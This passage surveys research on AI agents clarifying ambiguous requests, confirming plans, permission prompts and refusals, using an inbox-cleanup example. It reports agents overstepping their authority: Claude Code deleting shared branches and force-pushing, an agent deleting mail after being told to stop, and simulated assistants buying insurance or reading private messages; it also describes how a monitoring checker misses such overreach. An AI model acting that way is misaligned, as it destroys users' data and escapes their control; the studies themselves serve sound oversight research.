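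The system still relies on a language model to judge whether a question is necessary. *CONTRA* (2026), a later paper on coding agents, reports that methods of this kind often miss questions they should have asked. Its method gathers many possible questions and then checks which are worth asking. The title calls these "behavior-changing questions", which is close to the rule that a question has value only if the answer could change what the agent does. With a limit of five questions, the method chose better questions than the competing methods did in all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

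### Choosing a question by information gain

Once an agent has decided to ask, it needs a good question. Many systems choose the one that should reduce their uncertainty the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum covers all the candidate goals. Entropy is 0 if one goal is certain and 1.58 if three goals are equally likely. For the woman's inbox it is 1.14. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

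Gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The agent could ask, "Do you want to free up space?" She has a two-thirds chance of saying yes, and a yes would leave no uncertainty. If she says no, the agent still has to choose between A, with probability 0.83, and C, with probability 0.17, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.22 bits, so the question gains 0.92 bits.

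The same question has a decision value of 7.3, because asking it raises the average value of the outcome from 2.1 to 9.4. After a yes, the agent can delete, which is worth 10, and after a no, it should archive, which is worth 8.2. The table compares this question with some others.

| Question | Information gain | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want to free up space? | 0.92 bits | 7.3 |
| Do you want old mail archived? | 0.85 bits | 1.8 |
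| Should I stop promotions? | 0.31 bits | 0.6 |
| Which of these three do you want? | 1.14 bits | 7.9 |

"Should I stop promotions?" scores poorly on both measures, because the answer is almost certainly no and would leave the agent roughly where it was. The question about archiving gives almost as much information as the one about space but is worth only a quarter as much, because decision value gives more weight to doubt that could lead to a serious mistake, while information gain weighs all doubt equally. If she says no to archiving, there is still an 8% chance that she wants C, and so much is at stake that deletion is worth only 1.5.

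An agent that uses decision value to consider questions one at a time can reject questions that are worth asking together. Suppose the only available questions are about archiving and promotions, and each carries a penalty of 2. Neither seems worthwhile alone, since their values are 1.8 and 0.6. But the two answers together would identify her goal and be worth 7.9, well above the combined penalty of 4. Information gain is less prone to this problem. Echarghaoui and colleagues prove that choosing the most informative question each time, as their system BALAR does, gains on average at least 63% as much information as the best fixed set of the same size. The proof assumes that the answers are independent of each other once the user's true situation is known.

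Information gain is also easier to use because nobody has to specify how bad each mistake would be. A sensible compromise might be to use expected value to decide whether to ask, and information gain to choose the question.

### Testing questions on sample solutions

The inbox example has three goals, but most real requests have too many possible results to list. Kobalczyk and colleagues instead have a language model produce a sample of results that would fit the request. The model also proposes several questions and works out the answer to each one for every result in the sample. The system then asks the question with the highest information gain after subtracting a penalty for asking. If all the results are equally likely, the best yes/no question is the one that splits them in half.

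In one test, a model had ten rounds to guess an animal in a version of Twenty Questions. Each round, it listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and used the list to choose the best of five possible questions. This worked better than asking the model directly for a good question, or having it choose among five questions without the list. The advantage was large for GPT-3.5 Turbo and much smaller for the more capable GPT-4o mini.

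The system did worse when it weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities than when it treated them as equally likely. Those probabilities seem to have reflected the model's habits more than what a player might choose. But treating everything as equally likely throws away good evidence. In the inbox example, that would mean ignoring the woman's visit to the storage page, and the yes/no questions about A, B and C would all score 0.92 bits.

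Sampling also depends on variety, so Kobalczyk and colleagues had to ask the model for a "diverse and representative" list. As the game went on, the model increasingly named animals that contradicted earlier answers, so they added a step in which it checked its own list. Programming avoids some of these problems because a computer can run each candidate program to see what it does. In the programming tasks, the system asked either whether a particular test was correct or what the program should return for a particular input. After four questions, choosing questions by information gain produced more accurate programs than asking the model for questions directly. Open questions about the right output could be more informative than yes/no questions, but they would take a person more effort to answer.

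BALAR chooses among questions in much the same way but keeps explicit probabilities over what might be true of the user. Its test on medical cases shows how much the choice of question matters. With up to ten questions and the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-32B, the results were:

| How the system chose its questions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Highest information gain | 67.9% |
| The language model's own choice | 61.4% |
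| At random | 52.1% |

BALAR's accuracy also depended on its list of possibilities. When Echarghaoui and colleagues stopped it from adding new ones during the conversation, it still chose questions by information gain but got only 58.6% right. With its best settings and more questions, it got 73.6% right, compared with 83.6% when the system saw all the patient's information from the start.

The researchers picked those best settings using the same cases they reported results on, as earlier studies of the competing methods had done. When they instead chose BALAR's settings on half the cases and tested it on the other half, it was ahead in four of six comparisons. A language model played all the patients, and both this study and the one by Kobalczyk and colleagues used models well behind the current frontier. The advantage shrank with better models in the animal game, so the strongest models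 may gain less from this kind of help.

BALAR stops asking when one answer reaches a set probability, such as 90%, or when it runs out of questions. This rule is reasonable for a quiz but not for managing an inbox, because permanently deleting emails is slightly worse than doing nothing even when the user is 90% likely to want them deleted.

### Questions for real people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested a way of asking people about their preferences, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), in a study with 388 participants. GPT-4 spent up to five minutes finding out which articles a person would like to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. It asked yes/no or open questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants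 wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

The predictions improved faster with GPT-4's questions than with people's own descriptions in seven out of ten comparisons. Yes/no questions did better than descriptions in all three subjects, although there were too few participants to be sure of the result for stealing bread. People also found yes/no questions less mentally demanding than writing a description. For email agents, this suggests that answering a few questions can be easier for the user than writing a better request.

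Questions helped partly because people wanted different things. If everyone had wanted the same thing, GPT-4 could have relied on what people usually want. Similarly, an agent has little reason to ask whether a user wants to keep messages from her bank, since most people do.

### The burden on the user

How much a question burdens the user depends on when it comes as well as on how hard it is to answer. In studies with LookOut, Horvitz found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before an offer of help, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited before interrupting, and it could learn a particular user's timing from their behavior.

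If the user didn't reply, LookOut withdrew the question, waiting longer if it estimated that they probably wanted help. DWIM usually went ahead with its correction. Silence is a poor reason to delete someone's mail, but it may be a good enough reason to fix a misspelled command that the user can easily change back.

An agent can ask useful questions without slowing down much. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask only informative questions, which raised the success of customer-service agents while adding an average of 0.3 steps per task. But the customers were simulated and didn't get annoyed by questions. Most of these studies either count questions or penalize each one equally, while a real user would probably mind the fifth question much more than the first.

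### Leading questions

A question can also push the user towards an answer. If the agent asks "Shall I go ahead and free up some space for you?", people who only wanted a tidier inbox might agree. Suppose everyone who wants storage says yes, but so do 30% of the people who want something else. After a yes, the agent should be only 87% sure that the user wants storage, which is below the 91% it needs for permanent deletion. It should archive the mail whether she says yes or no, so the question doesn't help it decide. If the agent doesn't realise that the question was leading, it will take her yes at face value and delete the mail.

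Li and colleagues checked for a related problem by testing whether talking to GPT-4 changed what people wanted. They found no difference between the judgments of people who had answered its questions and those of people who had written descriptions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the conversations lasted only five minutes and GPT-4 had no plan to suggest. The researchers still warn that people may give too much weight to a model's predictions.

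### Unreliable answers

Even a neutral question can get a wrong answer. One participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People often don't know exactly what they want until they see an example, so an agent may learn more by showing the woman five messages it would delete than by asking her for a general rule.

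When a mistake would be serious, even occasional wrong answers greatly reduce a question's value. If the woman answers "Do you want to free up space?" wrongly one time in ten, perhaps because she misreads it, the question's value falls from 7.3 to 3.0. If she answers wrongly one time in five, the question is worth nothing, because deleting her mail would be too risky even if she said yes.

Kobalczyk and colleagues treat wrong answers and "I don't know" as noise and leave them out of their calculations. BALAR, by Echarghaoui and colleagues, handles vague answers better because users reply in their own words and a language model rates how well the reply fits each expected answer. If the woman said "Sort of, but mostly I can't find anything", BALAR could count that as partly yes and partly no, and change its probabilities less than it would for a plain answer. This doesn't help when she gives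 a clear but wrong answer.

Simulated users can be too helpful to test whether a model asks good questions. Deng and colleagues noticed that if the simulated customer explains everything in reply to any question, a model can do well with vague ones such as "Can you tell me more?" They used a stricter customer that gave details only when the question was specific and relevant. A vague question might try a real user's patience and get only "Just clean it up" in reply, which would give the agent no new information.

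Unreliable answers matter less when the user can undo the result. If the woman can restore deleted mail, the question about space is worth 3.4 when her answers are always right and is still worth 1.2 when one in five is wrong.

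## Confirming an interpretation before acting

An agent can still misunderstand a request after the user has answered its question. Before acting, it can show the user its interpretation so that they can correct it. It can do this in several ways, which catch different mistakes.

| Method | What the user sees | What it can reveal | What it can hide | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
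| Restatement | The goal and assumptions in a sentence or two | A wrong goal | A bad plan for the right goal | A few seconds |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A poor method | What the steps will do to particular items | Reading and perhaps editing |
| Tests and examples | Specific cases to accept or reject | A rule that gives wrong results in those cases | Problems in other cases | A short answer for each case |
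| Preview or dry run | Everything that would change | Items that shouldn't be there | Effects the list leaves out | Checking what may be a long list |
| Agreed scope | Limits on tools, time and money | A task that needs more access than the user would give | Bad choices within the limits | Setting limits, then deciding on exceptions |

### Restating the goal and assumptions

In a restatement, the agent says in its own words how it understands the request and what it has assumed. A restatement works best when it describes what will happen. The school-trip organiser, for example, wrote "Send a payment reminder to everyone who has paid." An agent that replied "I'll send the reminder to everyone who has paid" would only repeat the mistake. The organiser would be more likely to notice it if the agent replied "I'll ask for payment from the 43 families who have already paid."

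The restatement also has to mention the detail on which the plausible readings differ. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a programming project). The agent looked up branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Saying "I'll delete your old branches from the shared server" would have exposed the misunderstanding, but "I'll delete your old branches" would not, because it fits both readings.

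Restating a request gives little protection if the agent doesn't wait for a reply. In the Jargon File's story, DWIM reported how it had interpreted the command but immediately started deleting files.

A user can also agree with a restatement and still get a bad result. Suppose the email agent writes, "You want to free up storage, so I'll remove some large messages. Is that right?" The woman does want storage, so she says yes. The agent then permanently deletes all 300 messages over 10 MB, including 12 that held the only copies of her family photos. It was right about her goal but hadn't asked which large messages she could spare.

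Even if the agent is now certain that she wants storage, its confidence that the plan is harmless must still reach the 91% threshold for permanent deletion. At 80% confidence, deletion is worth −12 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. An agent that takes her yes as approval of the plan will skip this second calculation.

### Showing a plan

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Some research systems, such as Microsoft's Magentic-UI, also let the user edit the individual steps. For the inbox, the plan might be:

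1. Find every message over 10 MB.
2. Delete these messages permanently.
3. Report how much space is free.

The woman might decide that step 2 is too risky, or change step 1 to cover only advertising. Editing a step is often easier than explaining what is wrong with it and hoping the next plan is better. But the plan doesn't mention photos, so she has to remember that some of her large messages contain them.

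A vague step causes a different problem. If the plan said "Remove unneeded mail", she could approve it without knowing which messages the agent would remove, so it would be unclear what she had allowed. Anthropic met this difficulty when it built auto mode, in which a separate model checks Claude Code's riskier actions and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) didn't clearly authorise the agent to force-push, which can permanently overwrite earlier work.

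### Tests and examples

People may find it easier to judge a specific result than a general description. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A plan to "remove duplicates" fits both, but a user who sees the two results will probably know which one they want.

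Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for turning an informal request into conditions that a program can check. One system that does this is TiCoder. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes how it works:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It ranks the tests and shows the user the best one, favouring tests on which the programs disagree.
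4. The user accepts the test, rejects it, or marks it as undefined because the program should never receive such input.
5. TiCoder uses the answer to discard some programs and tests, then ranks the rest.

In Lahiri's example, a user wants the elements that two lists share. TiCoder proposes [2, 2] as the output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The user rejects it, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. Another version relies less on the model because the user supplies the correct output instead of judging a proposed one.

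In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less mentally demanding. The effect was large, but the group was small and worked on benchmark problems. An earlier study, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022), used simulated users and OpenAI's early Codex model. One to five answers from the simulated users raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 22 to 38 percentage points on one benchmark and by 25 to 54 on another. Current models solve far more of these problems without help, so they have less to gain.

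An email agent could choose examples in the same way. If it showed the woman five of the 300 large messages at random, there would be only a 19% chance that any of them contained the photos. It would do better to compare a few possible rules, such as "delete everything over 10 MB" and "delete everything over 10 MB except mail from people she writes to". Only the first rule would delete an album from her sister, so the agent should show her that message first. This works only if the agent considers a rule that would keep the album.

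A system can also write a general condition that covers cases the user never sees, but people are bad at noticing what such a condition leaves out. Lahiri describes a specification for the shared-elements program. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated check exposed the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

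The same check could help with the inbox. The agent could imagine a result in which the family photos are gone and notice that it still meets the earlier storage condition, which only requires the mailbox to be at least five gigabytes smaller. It could then add a condition about photos or ask the woman about them. However, this works only if the agent thinks of photos as something she might miss. Lahiri points out that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct.

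### Previews, dry runs and reversible steps

A preview lists what would change if the agent went ahead. In a dry run, the agent carries out its plan without making the changes, which can also reveal errors in execution. For example, if the agent mistakenly searched for messages over 1 MB, a user might see 3,000 messages listed when she expected a few hundred.

The photos would be on the list too, but she would have to find 12 messages among 300. The agent could help by grouping the messages by sender, with people she knows at the top. Even then, the list wouldn't show effects elsewhere, such as links that break when an attachment is deleted.

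OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* recommends that an assistant complete successful dry runs and make backups before taking irreversible steps, and that it keep a clear record of what it did and how to reverse it. It prefers actions the assistant can undo itself to those that would leave the user to repair the damage. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of old promotional email. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to list the newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them.

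That is a sensible offer if the user wants a tidier mailbox, but it probably won't help if they want more storage space. Moving mail to the bin may not free space either, because some mail services count it towards storage until the user empties the bin. The agent could still move the 300 messages there, tell the woman how much space she would gain, and ask her to look through them before it empties the bin, though this only delays the loss of the photos if she doesn't look.

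### An agreed scope

For longer tasks, the October 2025 *Model Spec* required the assistant to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understood. The scope set out which smaller goals the assistant could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop for approval. A product's design could settle part of the scope in advance. For example, a user who had selected "auto-apply code" in a coding app would expect the assistant to edit code without asking. In other cases, the assistant would negotiate the scope with the user.

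OpenAI illustrated this with a user who asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18 through their saved travel account, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant replies with a list that includes non-stop flights, three hotel nights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The user hadn't mentioned the budget, the deadline or non-stop flights, so the list lets them correct these assumptions. It also gives March 15 as the date they arrive in London. Flights from San Francisco usually land the next day, so the user would probably have to leave on March 14, but they might have meant to leave on the 15th.

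OpenAI wanted the platform to store each scope as a record that software could check and enforce. It suggested five fields. A record for the London trip might look like this, next to one for the inbox:

| Field | London trip | Inbox |
|---|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Travel search and booking | Search, preview, move to bin |
| latest_time | 24 hours from now | 6 p.m. today |
| max_cost | $4,000 | $0 |
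| tool_constraints | Use only the saved travel account | Never empty the bin |
| additional_details | Prefer non-stop flights; hotel near Canary Wharf | Keep personal mail |

Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit or a ban on emptying the bin. "Keep personal mail" is harder to enforce, because a person or a model has to decide which messages are personal. The ban on emptying the bin would have saved the photos, but the cost field wouldn't have, because deleting them costs nothing.

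The assistant had to stay within the scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. If it needed more freedom, it had to ask. Every scope also had to include an end time, when the assistant would stop until the user confirmed a new scope. Any other agents it used had to obey the same limits.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. Controlling side effects used to be a rule at the highest level, which users can't override, but is now a default that they can explicitly override. The new version still requires models to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. It also forbids models to get around restrictions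 by delegating, much as the earlier version required other agents to obey the same scope.

### Approving without reading

In 2025 OpenAI warned against making a scope so narrow that the assistant keeps asking about trivial actions, because users might get into the habit of confirming everything. That habit would undermine every method in this section, and there is good evidence that users of coding agents develop it.

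Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

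Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers became less careful as the session went on.

Many users bypass some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

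People seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Plans appear less often and usually come before the work begins, when changing direction is easy. However, plans may also contain more mistakes than single commands, and a user who rejects a plan may only want a small change. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the accepted plans were wrong.

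An agent can prompt users less often by stopping only when it is unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) or get approval (11%). But 32% of users' interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the agent was not asking for everything it needed. Anthropic adds that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary.

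Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it around 750 times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work well for code the user can restore, but it is riskier for permanent deletion, as Summer Yue found when her agent kept deleting mail after she told it to stop.

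### Permission rules written in advance

Another way to avoid constant prompts is to have users decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study run in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing their travel plans.

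The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the request. They included buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages. Participants used one of three systems:

- **Approval of every action:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
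- **Automated review:** 44 people used a system in which a model had already approved eight actions. They decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Their own rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

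| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under all three systems.

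The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to make most decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two kinds of overreach without blocking anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

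It's less clear why people who set rules then approved so much. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because they saw fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from who was asked, since people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. But this can't explain all of it, because even counting the actions that their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of overreach went ahead, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action.

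Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan defined overreach by what the user had originally asked for, and someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide they want it. But participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach that they had said before the simulated day should "never" happen. They may have reconsidered, or they may have paid less attention because no real money or data was at risk. People reported feeling in control under all three systems, so that feeling was a poor measure of how well they were protected.

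People asked to approve each action allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the overreach. They did much better than Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The studies differ in many ways, including their prompts. Yan's participants saw only 18, each describing the action in plain language, while the testers saw technical commands and sometimes more than 50 prompts.

Yan suggests that before a user chooses "ask", the system should preview the kinds of action it will ask about. It could also learn from repeated decisions and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. The woman with the inbox could then let the agent delete large advertisements without asking, forbid it to delete anything from her family, and decide on the rest herself.

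## Proposing a different plan

An agent may understand exactly what someone wants and see that the action they asked for won't achieve it. The agent then has to explain the problem and, if it can, suggest something that would work. Asking another question or confirming the plan wouldn't help.

### Finding obstacles in someone's plan

Some of the first research on this, in the 1970s, used a railway information desk as its example. A passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk replies, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The passenger never asked about the gate. Perrault, Allen and Cohen (1978), in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, explain such replies as help with a plan that the clerk has inferred. The clerk's reasoning goes roughly like this:

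1. The passenger wants to know the departure time, probably in order to board the train.
2. To board it, the passenger has to be at the right gate at the right time.
3. The passenger doesn't seem to know the time or the gate, so both are obstacles.
4. The clerk can remove both by stating them.

In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen turned the first step into rules. One rule is that someone who wants to do something plausibly wants its effects. They tested the rules in a program that played the station clerk. It is easy for a station clerk to work out what people want, since nearly everyone who comes to the desk wants either to board a train or to meet one.

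Some obstacles can't be removed. Perrault and colleagues point out that replying only "Two blocks east" would mislead a driver who asks for the nearest service station when it has shut for the night. "It's closed" is a better reply, although it doesn't answer the literal question.

They also suggest that a listener should doubt any interpretation in which the speaker plans something hard to do. That is sensible when the speaker knows about the difficulty. But the driver doesn't know that the station is closed, so a listener who applied the rule strictly would reject the correct interpretation because the plan can't work.

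### Four reasons to suggest something else

*Living Up to Expectations*, a 1980s paper by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, distinguishes the goal a person states from the one they intend. In one of its examples, a user asks how to delete all but the last version of a file. Their intended goal is to get back under a storage quota, which archiving other files might also achieve.

Their main example is a student who asks to drop a course to avoid failing it. If the deadline has passed, an adviser should say so and add that the student can still switch to auditing. If dropping the course would still leave a fail on the record, the adviser should mention that. If the student could get extra time to finish the work, that may be better than dropping the course. People expect an expert to volunteer this kind of information, so a student who hears of no alternative will conclude there isn't one.

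An email agent can run into similar problems, as well as requests whose purpose seems unwise.

| Problem | Inbox example | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The action won't work | She wants storage and asks the agent to archive old mail | Holding off, explaining why, and offering something that would work |
| It works, but at a cost she may not want | She wants a readable inbox and asks the agent to delete old mail for good | Pointing out the loss first and offering to archive instead |
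| There is a better way | She asks the agent to file each newsletter by hand, when one filter would do it | A brief suggestion, if it is worth her time |
| The goal seems unwise | She wants to erase all mail from a landlord who is suing her | A warning with the reason, then usually her decision |

A better method isn't always worth interrupting the user to suggest. Suppose the filter is worth 10 to her and filing by hand is worth 8. If there is a 40% chance that she would accept the filter, and the interruption takes attention worth 1, suggesting it changes the expected value by 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2. The agent should do as she asked and mention the filter when it reports back.

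An agent has the weakest grounds for objecting when it doubts the goal itself. It can check whether archiving frees space, but it can't learn everything that matters to the user from her mailbox. It may still know something she has overlooked, such as that the landlord's messages could be needed in court. How far companies should let a model press such objections is a dispute about paternalism, which belongs with their rules for model behaviour.

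### Finding the smallest change that would help

If no plan works, an agent can look for the smallest change in circumstances that would make one possible. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) calls such a change an excuse. A household robot that can't tidy the kitchen could say that it would be able to if someone unlocked the door.

In their main example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1, which is locked. The key is in room 2, which is also locked, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. The method narrows down the possible excuses as follows:

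1. **Exclude changes to the goal itself.** Starting the robot in room 1 would only assume the problem away.
2. **Remove unnecessary changes.** Moving both keys to room 0 would work, but moving either one is enough.
3. **Look for a deeper cause.** Unlocking room 1 would also work, but the robot could do that itself if it had the key. The missing key is therefore a better excuse.
4. **Compare costs.** If several good excuses remain, choose the one with the lowest total cost, using costs that the designers assign to each change.

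An ordinary planning program can do most of this. Göbelbecker and colleagues give it extra actions that alter the starting situation, but allow them only before the first real action. Each alteration carries such a large penalty that the program makes as few as it can. The plan with the lowest total penalty then begins with the excuse. If the excuse is something the robot could have brought about itself, the program repeats the search to find out what prevented the robot from doing so.

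The researchers tested this by deleting facts and objects from standard planning problems. A fast search found excuses for most of the problems within seconds, although some problems about storage took several minutes or were still unsolved after half an hour. A slower search that guaranteed optimal excuses solved fewer problems.

Suppose the email agent has to free five gigabytes but may not delete anything permanently. It could tell the user that the task would be possible if she connected her external drive. This is a better excuse than saying that the drive needs an archive folder, because the agent could create the folder itself once the drive was connected. Another excuse would be that the agent needs permission to empty the bin. Finding that a permission would solve the problem gives the agent a reason to ask for it, but doesn't entitle the agent to act as if it had been granted.

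### Explaining which wishes conflict

Excuses leave the goal alone, but sometimes the person has to give up part of what they asked for. Suppose the woman has four wishes:

- five more gigabytes of space
- no permanent deletions
- no spending
- everything done today

The agent can delete mail immediately for free. It can also buy storage, but the provider takes a day to add it. No plan satisfies all four of her wishes, and telling her only that wouldn't help her choose.

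*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which uses a language model to explain such problems to users, defines two useful kinds of set. A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of wishes that can't all come true, although they could if the person dropped any one of them. There are two here:

- space, no deletions and no spending
- space, no deletions and finishing today

A minimal correction set is a group of wishes that the person could drop to make the rest possible, with none dropped needlessly. Every correction set includes at least one wish from each conflict. She can therefore allow deletion, give up the extra space, or both pay and wait. Paying alone wouldn't be enough, because the storage would still arrive tomorrow.

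Four wishes have only 16 combinations to check, but 20 have more than a million. A long list of conflicts would also be hard to read. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) therefore suggests showing only the conflicts that involve the person's latest change. If she had first asked for space without deletions, the agent could have planned to buy storage. If she then added "today", it would need to show her only the conflict between the deadline and her first two wishes.

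*RADAR-X* (2020) starts from actions the user wanted to see in the plan. It can either show which of them conflict, so the user can remove one, or list the largest groups of them that would fit into a working plan. Choosing from a list is probably easier, but seeing the conflict may help the user think of a solution the system missed.

### Offering plans that really differ

When several plans would work, the agent may not know which the user would prefer. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) proposes generating a set of plans for the user to choose from. When the user picks one, the planner can look for others like it.

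People can't inspect a large set of plans, so the agent has to choose carefully which ones to propose. The plans with the best individual scores may be nearly identical. In this invented example, the woman is equally likely to care most about effort, keeping her mail, or money. Each score is how good a plan would be for her if she had that priority.

| Plan | Effort | Keeping mail | Money | Average |
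|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all mail over 10 MB | 9 | 2 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Delete all mail over 20 MB | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Buy more storage | 8 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

If the agent offers the two deletion plans and the user picks the one that suits her better, the result is worth 7.3 on average. If it offers the first deletion plan and the storage purchase, the result is worth 9.7, even though buying storage has the lowest average of the three plans. Offering all three adds nothing, so two options are enough. To choose the pair, the agent has to know what she might care about. If it only counted differences between steps, it could offer her two plans that delete the same messages in a different order.

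### Declining and giving a reason

An agent may also have to decline a command that it is able to carry out. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions a robot should consider before accepting one:

- Do I know how to do it?
- Am I physically able to?
- Can I do it now, given my other goals?
- Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
- Would it break any rule about what is acceptable?

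In one demonstration, a person tells a small robot to walk forward when it is facing an edge. The robot says it can't because there is "no support ahead". When the person repeats the command, the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot says "Okay" and walks forward at the next command.

By giving a reason, the robot told the person what would have to change, which a bare "I cannot do that" would not have done. Repeating the command didn't work because it added no information. This was a demonstration, not an experiment, and the programmers had written the rules for explaining refusals by hand. The robot also took the person's promise on trust. If a user answers an email agent's warning with "I have a backup", the agent should check that the backup exists, if it can, before permanently deleting anything.

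Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (2021) that the wording of a refusal matters too. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) propose that the more serious the violation, the more a refusal may threaten the person's self-image. Asking for the wrong kind of clean-up isn't a moral failing, so a plain reply such as "Archiving won't free any space, but I can list your largest messages" is enough.

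### Whether current agents notice the problem

An agent can't propose an alternative until it notices that something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing tool or a contradictory instruction. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

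The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models handled 81% of the normal tasks correctly but only 59% of those they should have stopped. They did best when a necessary tool was missing, getting 67% of pairs right, but got only 33% right when the user's constraints conflicted. Stronger models have since appeared, but being better at tasks may not be enough, because in this study it hardly predicted whether a model stopped when it should have.

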